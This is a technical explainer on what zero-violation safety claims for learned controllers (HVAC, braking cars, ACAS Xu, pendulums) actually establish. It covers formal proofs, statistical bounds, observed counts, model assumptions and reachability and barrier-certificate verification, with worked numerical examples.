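# Zero-violation safety claims for learned controllers: what deployment guarantees can and cannot establish

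## What a zero-violation claim says

A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, trained to control a machine such as a drone, humanoid robot, car or home heating system. A zero-violation claim is an assertion that the controller will always keep its machine within stated safety limits. The phrase appears in the titles and abstracts of research papers, and its meaning varies considerably between them. The claim may rest on a mathematical proof, a bound on a probability, or only the fact that the researchers observed no violations.

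### A house with a learned controller

The running example is heating and cooling, because most people can tell when the equipment fails. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026) trained heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) controllers for eight zones modelled on a group of test houses in Ben Guerir, Morocco. All of the work took place in a simulator. Every ten minutes, the controller receives 84 numbers, including each zone's temperature and humidity, the weather, the hour and the power draw. It returns 16 numbers, a heating and a cooling setpoint (target temperature) for each zone.

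The buildings with their equipment are the plant, which is the control engineer's word for the physical system under control. Controller and plant together form a closed loop: the setpoints change the room temperatures, the sensors measure the new temperatures, and the measurements go back into the controller. In symbols,

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, dₜ)

where s is the state of the system at time step t, a is the command that the controller issues, and d is a disturbance, meaning any influence that the controller does not choose, such as a cloud or a party. The function f stands for the physics.

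Ziadi and colleagues want to keep every zone between 20 and 26 °C. The states that meet this condition make up the safe set, and a violation is any time the system spends outside it. Whoever makes the claim chooses the safe set, so a violation may mean discomfort, as it does here, or a collision, as it would for a car.

The controllers came out of reinforcement learning, which is a method of trial and error. The program issues a command and gets back a numerical score called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the network so that commands that score well become more likely. The reward for the houses was

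r = −ω · λ₁ · (power) − (1 − ω) · λ₂ · (degrees outside the band, summed over the zones)

with ω, between 0 and 1, setting the weight of energy against comfort, and the two λ constants bringing power and degrees to a common scale.

A penalty like this lowers a controller's score for violations but doesn't forbid them, so a controller can still score well by violating the limits whenever that saves enough electricity. Over a simulated year, one of the two learned controllers had at least one zone outside the band in 15.4% of time steps, and the other in 37.8%. A conventional rule-based controller did worse, at 46.6%. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) puts such penalties on the lowest of its three levels of safety, where the design only encourages the system to respect its limits. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists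 the closed-loop guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning, which learns without any description of the plant's physics, as "none intrinsic".

A system can be inside the safe set and still be bound to leave it whatever the controller does, as when a car is some way from a wall but already going too fast to stop. Luo and Ma (2021), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, call such states irrecoverable. Houses presumably have irrecoverable states too. One of the simulated zones holds up to eight people in 16 square metres and warms quickly, so at 25.9 °C it may be too late for the cooling to help. For this reason control theorists look for an invariant, a set of states that the modelled closed loop never leaves once inside. If an invariant lies wholly within the safe set and the system starts in the invariant, no violation can occur in the model.

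### Three meanings of zero

In the most demanding sense, zero violations means that no run of a mathematical model of the closed loop ever leaves the safe set. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, give a definition that a computer can check. They begin with a set S₀ of permitted starting states and calculate the reachable set: all the states that the modelled loop can get to within H control steps, including those it passes through between one command and the next. The controller is "certified safe to horizon H" if

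Reach_H(S₀) ∩ Unsafe = ∅

or in words, if no reachable state is an unsafe one. The horizon is the length of time that the guarantee covers. With one command every ten minutes, H = 144 is a day, and the certificate implies nothing about the following morning. An unlimited horizon takes something extra. At some step the calculation has to arrive at an invariant, with every state reachable at the next step already among those reachable at the present one.

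For many systems nobody can compute the reachable set exactly, and for a broad class that mixes continuous motion with discrete switching the problem is formally undecidable. Verification programs therefore deliberately compute a set that is too large. If this set covers every trajectory the model allows and contains no unsafe states, the modeled system is safe. A verifier whose sets always cover every trajectory is sound, meaning that it never certifies a false property. It can still fail to confirm a true one, because the extra states may include unsafe states that no actual run reaches. So a controller that fails certification is not necessarily unsafe, as Kresse and colleagues note. The overestimate also tends to grow, because in a closed loop the network's outputs influence its next inputs and an error at one step compounds at later steps, as Everett (2021) points out in *Neural Network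 Verification in Control*.

The outcomes a model allows depend on its disturbance set, the range of unpredicted influences the analyst has included. A robust proof holds for every sequence of disturbances drawn from that set but doesn't cover disturbances outside it. Schoellig and colleagues count the model's own errors as disturbances. If the model's temperature prediction can be off by half a degree per step, the set must include errors of up to half a degree.

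A statistical guarantee gives up "never" in exchange for a stated risk. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the requirement as

P(sₜ is in the safe set for every t from 0 to T) ≥ 1 − δ

with δ strictly between 0 and 1. Taken literally this is a claim that violations are rare, and the word "zero" does not belong in it. The horizon matters even more here than it does for a proof. Mestres and colleagues train their robots in episodes of ten seconds. Suppose that δ were 0.01 for each episode. An hour contains 360 such stretches, and if they were independent, the chance of getting through the hour without a violation would be 0.99³⁶⁰, which is less than 3%.

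When a bound on risk comes from data, it needs a second number to account for the chance that the data were unrepresentative. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) uses a separate symbol for each. Its α limits the risk that, at a given step, the real system falls short of the model's safety prediction by more than an allowed margin. Its δ limits the chance that the statistical test ever approves a margin that fails this standard. Mestres and colleagues use δ for the risk of a violation, so the δ values in the two papers are not comparable.

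The remaining sense of zero is a count of the violations researchers saw in a set of trials. *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) describes a safety filter, a run-time component that corrects a controller's commands when they would break a limit. The filter "fully eliminated violations" on a seven-joint robot arm, but on a real humanoid robot it reduced them from 10.04 per second to 0.80 per second. The zero therefore applies only to the arm trials. How much we can infer from it about later runs depends on how many trials there were and how the testers chose them.

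One paper can use more than one of these meanings. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac and Akametalu, 2017) proves safety guarantees and also reports that a real quadrotor learned to fly "without ever crashing". The safety analysis models the quadrotor as a point mass, while the crash record comes from the physical vehicle.

### Zero while learning and zero afterwards

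That quadrotor avoided crashing while it was still learning, which is different from avoiding crashes once in service. Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, so a controller that learns on real hardware can do damage before it performs well. A controller that learns in a simulator can crash many times without damaging anything, so its training record matters little to the people who use the finished product.

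Luo and Ma wanted to eliminate violations during training. Earlier methods went through at least 80 unsafe runs on a simple simulated pendulum, because they learned what was unsafe by doing it. Luo and Ma's method had none on a few simulated tasks with two to four state variables. This zero is a count of observed violations, and they state in a footnote that end-to-end formal guarantees were not their goal.

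*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has "Zero Constraint Violation" in its subtitle and proves a theorem to support it. The method begins with an estimation phase, during which it may run unsafe controllers. With probability at least 1 − δ, every controller it runs after that phase satisfies the constraints, so the violations from then on add up to exactly zero.

Some controllers keep learning while in service, so their training and deployment periods coincide. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports on one such heating controller in a real house. It began by imitating the previous controller and improved from there, so the occupants avoided the erratic early stage of learning from scratch.

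### From the model to the real system

A proof concerns a model, while a buyer or a regulator wants to know about a building. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, who combed 104 papers for the assumptions behind their guarantees, set out the connection in one line:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The sign ⊨ means "satisfies", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". The letter m is the model, and x is the set of design-stage artifacts, such as training data, calibration logs and the trained network. The model guarantee, Ĝ, is the safety property established for m and x. On the right-hand side, w is the real system, e is the environment it operates in, and the deployment guarantee, G, is the property asserted of w and e. An assumption A is a condition on how the model and artifacts relate to the real system and its environment, so it applies to all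 four together, written u = (w, e, m, x).

The Moroccan houses illustrate each term. Ziadi and colleagues retrained one of their controllers with nearly all the weight on comfort and certified that the new version keeps every zone between 20 and 26 °C, which is Ĝ. Their model m rests on a few constants that cap how strongly the next room temperature can respond to the current temperature, the weather, the commands and disturbances. The artifacts x include the network and the simulated records from which they estimated those caps. The real system w would be the houses, and e their actual weather and tenants. A must then include, among much else, that the true responses are no stronger than the estimated caps. An estimate based on the largest response in a finite record can be too low. Ziadi and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate is only as good as these estimates and the conditions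 they cover. They leave tests on physical buildings to future work, and nobody has yet established G.

Now suppose that A is false. The implication has two conditions on its left side, and if either fails, it supports no conclusion about the right, including that the house will get too cold. The tenants may leave a window open all January, which the disturbance set does not include, and the rooms may still stay at 21 °C, but the implication no longer guarantees that they will. Li and colleagues define an assumption as "a necessary condition" for a guarantee to hold. This wording could mislead, because the condition is necessary for the argument, but the system can be safe without it.

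In Mestres and colleagues' experiments with a humanoid robot and a drone, the number of practice runs per update and the size of the updates did not meet the requirements of their theorems, so the proved bounds do not strictly apply. The drone still avoided its obstacles, and the robots were safer in practice than the bounds would have suggested.

If the property holds in the model but the real system violates it, at least one assumption was false. With a home heating controller, a single cold room is enough to show this, but not to show which assumption failed. A year without violations provides much less evidence about the assumptions, because a house can stay warm for reasons unrelated to the proof.

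A safety guarantee can account for the size of the mismatch between model and system, rather than failing completely when they differ. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (2026) derives a lower bound on the probability that a controller trained on a simplified model stays safe on the full system. How much safety degrades in the transfer depends partly on how closely a low-level controller, which turns commands into motion, follows the learned controller's commands.

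A claim also needs an operating domain, meaning the conditions of use it covers, such as this type of house, this climate, and equipment in working order. The operating domain describes the world and is easily confused with the disturbance set, which is part of the model. The claim is sound only if every influence that can occur within the domain has a counterpart in the disturbance set. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* reports that, in a real house, a fixed rule barring setpoints below 17 °C ensured that the house "never dropped to unsafe temperatures regardless of the policy's output". The rule holds for anything the network might output, but it governs the thermostat's target, and the air temperature follows that target only while the heating works and can keep up with the cold outside. Those two conditions belong in the operating domain,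 where a householder could check them.

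## Stating the claim so that it can be checked

A braking car shows what a safety claim has to contain, because the physics fits on one line. Suppose that a learned controller is driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when its sensor picks up a stationary obstacle. The car carries on at full speed for a reaction time of 0.5 s and then brakes at 8 m/s². It needs

v·t + v²/2a = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 8) = 10 + 25 = 35 m

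to stop, where v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration. If the gap is 40 m, the car stops with 5 m to spare, and an analyst can certify that it won't hit the obstacle.

On a wet road the tyres may only grip well enough to brake at 4 m/s². The car then needs 10 m to react and 50 m to brake, or 60 m in total. It reaches the obstacle after 30 m of braking, still travelling at √(20² − 2 × 4 × 30) ≈ 12.6 m/s, or about 45 km/h. The proof is still correct, but it assumes that the car brakes at 8 m/s².

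The crash happened on a wet road, so it refutes the claim "The car never hits an obstacle 40 m ahead" but not "On a dry road, the car never hits an obstacle 40 m ahead." If the developer doesn't mention road conditions and explains after the crash that the claim was meant only for dry roads, nobody can test the claim, because the developer can explain away the next crash in the same way.

### What the claim has to fix

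A checkable claim has to specify nine things. For each one, the table gives its value in the braking example and a case that the claim would fail to rule out if it omitted that item. Everything else in each case stays as in the original calculation.

| Field | In the braking claim | If the claim leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | The car does not touch the obstacle | A reader may take "safe" to mean 10 m of clearance, and the car stops only 5 m short |
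| Starting states | Speed at most 20 m/s, gap at least 40 m | At 22 m/s the car needs just over 41 m |
| Horizon | Until the car stops, and for as long as it stays stopped | A claim about the first 2 s is true even on the wet road, where the crash comes at 2.3 s |
| Disturbance set | Level road, no push from behind | A steep descent that takes 1.5 m/s² off the braking raises the distance to nearly 41 m |
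| Sensing accuracy | The measured gap is the true gap | A reading 6 m too long means a true gap of 34 m, and the car hits at 4 m/s |
| Timing | Braking starts within 0.5 s | A delay of 0.8 s raises the distance to 41 m |
| Actuator limits | The brakes can deliver 8 m/s² | Worn brakes that manage 6 m/s² need 43 m |
| Other agents | The obstacle stands still | A lorry reversing towards the car at 2 m/s covers 6 m in the 3 s that the car takes to stop, and 35 + 6 = 41 |
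| Operating domain | Dry, paved road | On a wet road the car needs 60 m |

The horizon is the easiest field to abuse, because almost any controller is safe over a short enough one. Two seconds after detecting the obstacle, the car on the wet road has travelled 35.5 m without hitting anything, but it is already in an irrecoverable state.

Stating each tolerance separately isn't enough either, because they all draw on the same 5 m of spare distance. A sensor that reads 3 m too long is harmless alone, because the true gap is still 37 m and the car needs 35 m. An extra 0.15 s of delay is also harmless alone, because the car then needs 38 m and has 40 m. With both faults at once, the car needs 38 m but has only 37 m. So a claim has to specify which combinations of errors it allows, and the proof has to cover the worst of them.

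### What published guarantees state

Some of these fields appear in the research literature far more often than others. Li and colleagues reviewed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on control (36 papers), verification (43) and runtime assurance (25), which means checking and correcting systems while they run. They extracted each passage that stated a guarantee, a condition behind it, or what would follow if the condition failed, and found 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They looked for phrases such as "provided that" and "subject to" as well as the word "assume", and excluded conditions too vague to be false, such as an environment that "behaves reasonably".

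Next they labelled each assumption with one or more of 14 tags, such as sensing, timing or model validity. They settled on the tags using a pilot batch, then grouped them into four categories. They coded a 10–20% sample twice to check consistency. Because an assumption can have several tags, the percentages below are shares of the 637 tags, not of the 423 assumptions.

| Category | Share of tags | What it includes |
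|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | The form of the model, its fidelity, properties of neural networks |
| External constraints | 19.0% | Environment, other agents, people, faults, simulators and other fixed tools |
| Physical | 18.7% | Real-world physics, actuators, starting states, timing |
| Interface and estimation | 8.5% | Sensing and perception |

The gap between 53.8% and 8.5% does not necessarily mean that perception is neglected, since a proof may well need five conditions on its model and only one on its sensors. Perception tags also make up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind guarantees about performance or feasibility (whether a valid plan exists). This is stronger evidence of neglect, because failing to detect a pedestrian is primarily a safety problem.

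Sensing assumptions can be stated precisely. Li and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Liren Yang and Necmiye Ozay on controllers that sometimes lose measurements. The paper's safety guarantee holds if no more than k of any m consecutive measurements are missing. An engineer could quickly check this condition against a sensor log.

Li and colleagues also found that many safety guarantees hold only from declared starting states. Such a guarantee can still be useful, as a certificate for 20 m/s is to anyone who drives at that speed. Readers go wrong when they assume that the certificate also covers motorway speeds, or when they compare two "robust" controllers whose proofs assume different starting states.

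Their advice to authors begins here. A paper should say outright whether its guarantee depends on the starting state. If it does, the paper should describe the set of permitted starting states, give its size and show how the result changes as the set grows. For sensing, they ask for bounds on noise, dropouts and delay, and for a brief analysis with these bounds tightened and relaxed. For neural networks they want at least a few numbers, such as a Lipschitz bound, which caps how fast the output can change as the input changes. For random influences they propose a template:

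Pr_D[ Pr_Ω[guarantee holds] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the data collected at the design stage, Ω covers the chance events during a run, α is the acceptable risk of a failed run, and δ is the risk that unrepresentative data made the controller look safer than it is.

The survey has weak points, most of which its authors acknowledge. Tagging by hand is subjective. The broadest tag, for the chosen form of the model, accounts for 35.5% of the total and may include assumptions about sensors or networks that belonged under other tags. The selection favoured papers with explicit guarantees, which probably inflates the counts for modelling and verification. It also excluded research on real-time scheduling and human interaction, which partly explains the low counts for timing and human behaviour. Finally, because the survey covers only papers, an assumption it records as missing may have been known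 to the engineers but left out of an eight-page conference paper for lack of space.

### A zero that rests on counting

The fields also help in reading individual claims. Three papers published between 2018 and 2024 claimed that their learned controllers would never violate constraints, and later work has qualified or extended each one.

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, wanted zero violations throughout learning. They had machines such as data-centre cooling units in mind, and tested their method on four simulated tasks. In two of them a ball chases a target inside a box. In the others a spaceship crosses a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena. Before the main training, a small neural network learns how a command changes some quantity of concern, such as the distance to a wall, over one time step:

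c(next state) ≈ c(state) + g(state) · a

where c is the quantity, a is the command and g is the network's estimate of how strongly each part of the command acts on c. During operation a "safety layer" makes the smallest change to the controller's command that keeps the predicted c within its limit.

This assumes that the dynamics are deterministic, that a command affects c roughly linearly, and that at most one limit matters at a time. It also assumes that a correction made one or a few steps ahead comes soon enough, which it often wouldn't for a car with a 35 m stopping distance. Dalal and colleagues allowed for inertia by starting corrections 0.05 from the walls in a corridor 1 unit wide. That margin was enough for their spaceship, but the method cannot calculate how large the margin needs to be.

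The paper's one formal result is that a short formula finds the smallest correction *according to the learned model*. No theorem covers the ball or spaceship tasks, so the zero violations reported for them are an observed count. With the safety layer on, no evaluation episode ended in a violation in any of the ten training runs on each task. When the researchers relied on penalties in the reward instead, a significant share of episodes did. Episodes lasted at most 15 to 45 seconds, depending on the task.

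The count also omits any violations that occurred while the researchers collected data to train g. They ran 1,000 episodes of random commands per task, ending each at a time limit or at the first violation. They suggest that in a real plant, a conservative backup controller would step in at a violation, and the operator could set the safety limit cautiously enough that crossing it does no damage. They also found that when they held one random command for a whole episode, g predicted more accurately on the resulting data but the safety layer protected less well, so a low prediction error is poor evidence of safety.

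The same safety layer did not keep its record on different tasks. In *Model-free Safe Control for Zero-Violation Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, He and Liu (2021) ran it in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, and it did not reduce violations during training. They attribute this to the linear approximation, which becomes inaccurate when the dynamics are strongly nonlinear, and to the lack of any guarantee that a safe correction exists.

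### Zeros that rest on theorems

Zhao and colleagues replaced the learned linear model with a simulator. Before each move, their program tries out candidate commands in the simulator and scores the outcomes with an index:

φ = σ + Dⁿ − dⁿ − k·ḋ

Here d is the distance to the obstacle, ḋ is the rate at which that distance changes, D is the smallest distance allowed, and σ, n and k are positive constants. The index φ rises as the robot gets closer and as it approaches faster, so a fast approach counts as dangerous from further away. The program accepts a command only if, one step later, φ will be zero or less or, when φ is already positive, no higher than it is now.

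Zhao and colleagues prove that a robot which starts at a safe distance with φ ≤ 0 always stays safe. The proof requires deterministic dynamics, limits on acceleration and turning, a command for every combination of acceleration and turning within those limits, at most one critical obstacle at a time, and a time step that shrinks to zero. They call these conditions easy to meet, though no digital controller meets the last one exactly. The constants must also satisfy a rule involving the robot's maximum closing speed and maximum braking. A wet road would make that braking figure wrong, with the same result as for the car.

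"Model-free" here means that nobody has to write down equations. The method still needs a simulator as its model, and the theorem holds for the real robot only if the simulator predicts its behavior correctly. In the experiments, the method apparently made its predictions with the same simulator the robot was moving in, so there was no model gap. There were no violations in any setup over five training runs each, including tasks with four obstacles and a robot with 12 control inputs. Simulation took 98% of the method's computing time, which matters for the timing field because a real robot would have to wait for the simulation results.

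*Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) is a fuller treatment of the conference paper *Model-free Safe Control*. It gives proofs for both continuous and discrete time and adds that a system outside the safe set returns to it in finite time. The method still queries a simulator.

*POLICEd RL* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) builds the safety property into the network and uses no run-time correction. The constraint is a single linear inequality, y ≤ d, where y is a weighted sum of the state variables. A buffer strip lies just below the limit. A training technique called POLICE forces the network's output to be an affine function of the state (a linear function plus a constant) everywhere in the strip. The system's dynamics need not be affine, and ε bounds the error in approximating y's rate of change with an affine function.

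The theorem says that if y falls at a rate of at least 2ε at every corner of the strip, no trajectory can cross it. The argument is short:

1. At a corner the true rate of change is at most −2ε, and the approximation is off by at most ε, so the approximate rate is at most −ε.
2. An affine function on a convex region takes its largest value at a corner, so the approximate rate is at most −ε throughout the strip.
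3. The true rate exceeds the approximate one by at most ε, so it is at most zero, and y cannot rise through the strip.

Checking the corners therefore replaces checking infinitely many states. But a box in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners, which is too many to check for large systems. For a controller that acts in discrete steps, the strip must also be wide enough that the system can't jump over it in one step.

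The guarantee depends on ε, which Bouvier and colleagues estimated from sampled states. Their estimate was about 0.7 for a simulated pendulum balancing on a cart, and they say the guarantee fails if the estimate is too low. The certificate for the Moroccan houses had the same weakness.

Given a correct ε, they proved a limit on the pendulum's angular velocity: once the pendulum is leaning between 0.1 and 0.2 radians and moving back, it won't start tipping outwards again. Most people would want a limit on the angle, so that the pendulum doesn't fall over. They didn't prove one, but in tests from many starting positions, their controller succeeded from a wider range than an ordinary one. The motor's push acts on the angle's acceleration, so the angle responds with a delay. A constraint on the angle therefore has relative degree 2, meaning that one must differentiate the angle twice before the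 motor command appears. The same is true of a constraint on a braking car's position.

The most impressive zero-violation result from Bouvier and colleagues is an observed count that their theorem does not cover. A simulated seven-joint arm stayed out of a forbidden box in all 500 test episodes, while two rival safety methods kept it out in 89.9% and 86.2% of episodes. The theorem covers one linear inequality, but a box needs several, and they list multiple constraints as future work.

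Set against the nine fields, the three claims look like this:

| Field | Safety layer (2018) | Simulator queries (2021) | Buffer strip (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Distance to walls | Distance to obstacles in a plane | One linear inequality |
| Starting states | Random positions | Safe distance and φ ≤ 0 | Any state within the limit |
| Horizon | One episode, at most 45 s | Unlimited | Unlimited |
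| Disturbance set | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Sensing accuracy | Own position and speed exact | Exact, by implication | Exact |
| Timing | Fixed steps | Steps shrinking to zero | Steps too short to jump the strip |
| Actuator limits | Left to the simulator | Bounds on acceleration and turning | Commands within a given set |
| Other agents | None | One critical obstacle at a time | None |
| Operating domain | Four simulated tasks | Safety Gym | Simulated pendulum and arm |

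None of the three allows for a gust of wind or a misread distance. Zhao et al. and Bouvier et al. both say existing robust control methods could extend their results to uncertain dynamics, but neither paper includes that extension.

Later the same year, Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024) supplied the missing proof for the pendulum's angle in *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems*. They defined the strip by both angle and angular velocity, so that the permitted velocity shrinks to zero as the angle approaches its limit. They claim that a pole that reaches 0.1 radians at less than 1 radian per second will not pass 0.2 radians, as long as the cart stays clear of the ends of its track and below a stated speed. They make no claim about poles that arrive faster, because some of those cannot be stopped in time. The dynamics are still deterministic, and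 ε, now 0.53, still comes from samples. Both demonstrations, the pendulum and a space shuttle landing, ran in simulation.

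## Proving that the controlled system stays safe in the model

Most programs for verifying neural networks examine the network on its own, checking whether any input in a given range can produce a bad output. But a collision develops over many control steps, and each command changes the inputs that follow, so a proof about the network is only part of a proof about the closed loop. One well-studied aircraft system failed in the part that a proof about the network doesn't cover.

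### Proofs about the network alone

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. When another aircraft (the intruder) comes near, it issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak (1.5° per second) or strong (3° per second) turn to the left or right. The designers computed the advisories in advance and stored them in a table of more than 2 GB, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers then compressed an early version of the table into 45 small neural networks that need less than 3 MB. The system picks a network based on the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. Each network takes the distance to the intruder, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft, and scores each advisory.

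A network of this kind has 300 artificial neurons called ReLUs, which pass positive inputs through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Each ReLU therefore has two cases, and 300 of them have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a program that avoids checking most of these combinations. The program searches for an input that violates a stated property, starting from values that may break some of the ReLU rules and correcting them one at a time. It considers a neuron's two cases separately only if repeated corrections fail to fix that neuron's values. If the search ends without finding a violating input, the property holds.

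They tested ten properties. Six held on every network they tried. Two of those six require that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain encounters where the intruder is directly ahead. A seventh held on 41 networks, but the check timed out on four. The check of an eighth timed out on the only network tested. The other two properties had counterexamples. One was acceptable behaviour, and the other showed a disagreement between the network and the original table that called for retraining.

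All ten have the form that Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give for the standard verification problem:

for every input x, P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

where f is the network, P describes the inputs of interest and Q describes acceptable outputs. The network runs once. If it never advises "clear of conflict" with an intruder ahead, it must advise a turn, but the turn could be in the wrong direction or too late, or the network could reverse it a second later. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to verify that following the advisories avoids collisions.

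In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analyzed the closed-loop system under the most favorable assumptions they could. In their model, the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the drone follows every advisory instantly and exactly. A collision here means a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart. Encounters start with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, just outside the system's range.

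Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collisions. They divided all possible collision states into 1,267,200 groups and calculated where the aircraft could have been one second before. Then they ran the networks on those earlier states, kept those where the networks gave the necessary command, and went back another second. They stopped when they reached a permitted starting state or had no earlier states left. To keep the number of network runs finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before giving them to the networks.

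The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. The original networks also collided when these cases were replayed without the rounding. In one case, the drone is already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turns it back. In another, the advisory flips from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumps from −180° to 180°. Both angles describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

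These collisions are compatible with everything Katz and colleagues proved. They also concern the early neural-network prototype, not the table that it compressed.

Bak and Tran got a safety proof by restricting the operating domain. If the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the version with rounded inputs never collides in the model. The proof took about 32 minutes. It doesn't cover the original networks, so a drone relying on it would have to round its inputs in the same way. With the original networks, the drone can collide at 964 feet per second, just below that range.

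Random simulation would probably have missed that case. Bak and Tran also simulated 150 million encounters in which the aircraft were closing vertically. About seven ended in a collision, and the drone was flying at 343 feet per second or slower in all of them.

### Following every trajectory at once

Bak and Tran's backward search is a form of reachability analysis. The more common form runs forwards, from all the permitted starting states at once. A trolley on a rail is enough to show how it works. Its position is x metres, and at each step

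next x = x + 0.5u + w, with u = −max(0, x)

The controller u is a neural network with a single ReLU. The disturbance w can take any value from −0.05 to 0.05, and the trolley starts between 0.8 and 1.0.

The simplest method keeps a lowest and a highest value for each quantity:

1. If x is in [0.8, 1.0], then u is in [−1.0, −0.8] and 0.5u is in [−0.5, −0.4].
2. Adding the lowest values of x and 0.5u gives 0.3, and adding the highest gives 0.6.
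3. The disturbance widens this to [0.25, 0.65].

The upper end, 0.65, comes from adding x = 1.0 to a command of −0.8. That pair can't occur, because the controller only issues −0.8 when x is 0.8. A better method remembers that u depends on x. Since x is positive throughout the starting range, u = −x, and the equation becomes

next x = x − 0.5x + w = 0.5x + w

This gives [0.4, 0.5] before the disturbance and [0.35, 0.55] after it, which is the exact answer. The plain intervals are twice as wide, and the difference grows with every step:

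| Step | Plain intervals | Exact reachable set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0.8, 1.0] | [0.8, 1.0] |
| 1 | [0.25, 0.65] | [0.35, 0.55] |
| 2 | [−0.125, 0.575] | [0.125, 0.325] |
| 3 | [−0.4625, 0.625] | [0.0125, 0.2125] |

Both methods are sound, but they can return different verdicts. Suppose the trolley must be below 0.62 after one step. The exact set proves that it will be. The plain intervals include positions up to 0.65, so a verifier using them can't certify the trolley. It has no example of a violation either, so it has to return "unknown". If the limit were 0.5, the verifier could find a violation by trying x = 1.0 with w = 0.05, which puts the trolley at 0.55.

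Splitting the starting set can resolve an unknown verdict. Plain intervals take the starting range [0.8, 0.9] to [0.30, 0.55] and the range [0.9, 1.0] to [0.35, 0.60]. Both results are below 0.62, so the cruder method now succeeds as well. With k equal pieces, the highest value is 0.55 + 0.1/k, so splitting can bring the answer as close to the exact one as the available computation allows. The computation needed rises steeply with the number of state variables. Cutting each range in half makes two pieces for the trolley but 2¹² = 4,096 for a quadrotor with 12 variables. Everett describes a way to save some of this work by first running a sample of inputs through the network, then splitting a piece no further once its computed outputs lie within the range that the samples covered.

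For larger networks, the usual way to track how outputs depend on inputs is to enclose each neuron's graph between two straight lines. If a ReLU's input range is entirely positive or entirely negative, a single line describes it exactly, as with the trolley. If the range includes zero, the graph bends, and the two lines leave a gap around the bend. A verifier can close the gap by treating positive and negative inputs as separate problems, but it then has two problems to solve. Bounding, splitting and bounding again is called branch and bound.

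*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes CLIPPER, a verifier that applies branch and bound to the controller and the physics together. CLIPPER encloses each nonlinear term in the equations of motion between flat surfaces. It can split either a neuron or a range of states, whichever it estimates will tighten the result more, and it can split states at later steps as well as at the start.

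CLIPPER first calculates a box of possible states for each step, using only the previous box. This is quick, but it discards the connections between variables and between steps. Boxes are especially loose when the motion rotates the reachable set. A square rotated by 45° needs a box with twice its area to contain it, and if that box also rotates by 45°, the next box must double the area again. If the check fails, CLIPPER tries again with bounds written in terms of the starting state and all the disturbances so far.

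### Proofs with no time limit

A safety proof over a short horizon can miss a defect in the trolley's controller. Suppose the trolley must never go below −0.1, where the rail ends. The lowest positions it can reach at steps 4, 5 and 6 are exactly −0.04375, −0.09375 and −0.14375, so the controller can be proved safe for five steps but can fail on the sixth. Once x is negative, max(0, x) is zero and the controller does nothing, so an unlucky run of disturbances can push the trolley 0.05 lower at every step.

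If the controller were u = −x, it would push the trolley back toward 0 from both sides, and the next x would always be 0.5x + w. In the range from −0.1 to 1.0, the worst disturbance takes the trolley from the bottom to 0.5 × (−0.1) − 0.05 = −0.1, and from the top to 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.05 = 0.55. Every state in the range leads back into the range, so the range is an invariant and these two calculations cover all future time.

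Computing further exact reachable sets would not have produced this proof, because none of them lies inside the one before it. Each set is 0.2 wide, and its lower end is slightly below the previous set's, approaching −0.1 but never reaching it. A person or program had to propose a larger set and check that instead.

A barrier certificate is a common way of presenting such a proposal. It is a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

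1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state.
2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
3. If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(next x) ≤ 0 for every disturbance in the disturbance set.

The first and third conditions keep B at or below zero forever, and the second makes B positive in every unsafe state, so the system never reaches one. For the improved trolley, B(x) = (x + 0.1)(x − 1) works because it is at most zero between −0.1 and 1.0 and positive everywhere else. Continuous time has no next step, so the third condition instead requires B to be falling (dB/dt < 0) wherever B = 0, which prevents any trajectory from crossing the boundary outwards.

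The third condition has to hold for every state with B ≤ 0, including states the system would never visit in practice, so checking it at sampled states doesn't prove it. Failing to find a barrier certificate doesn't show that the system is unsafe either, because a more complicated function might have worked.

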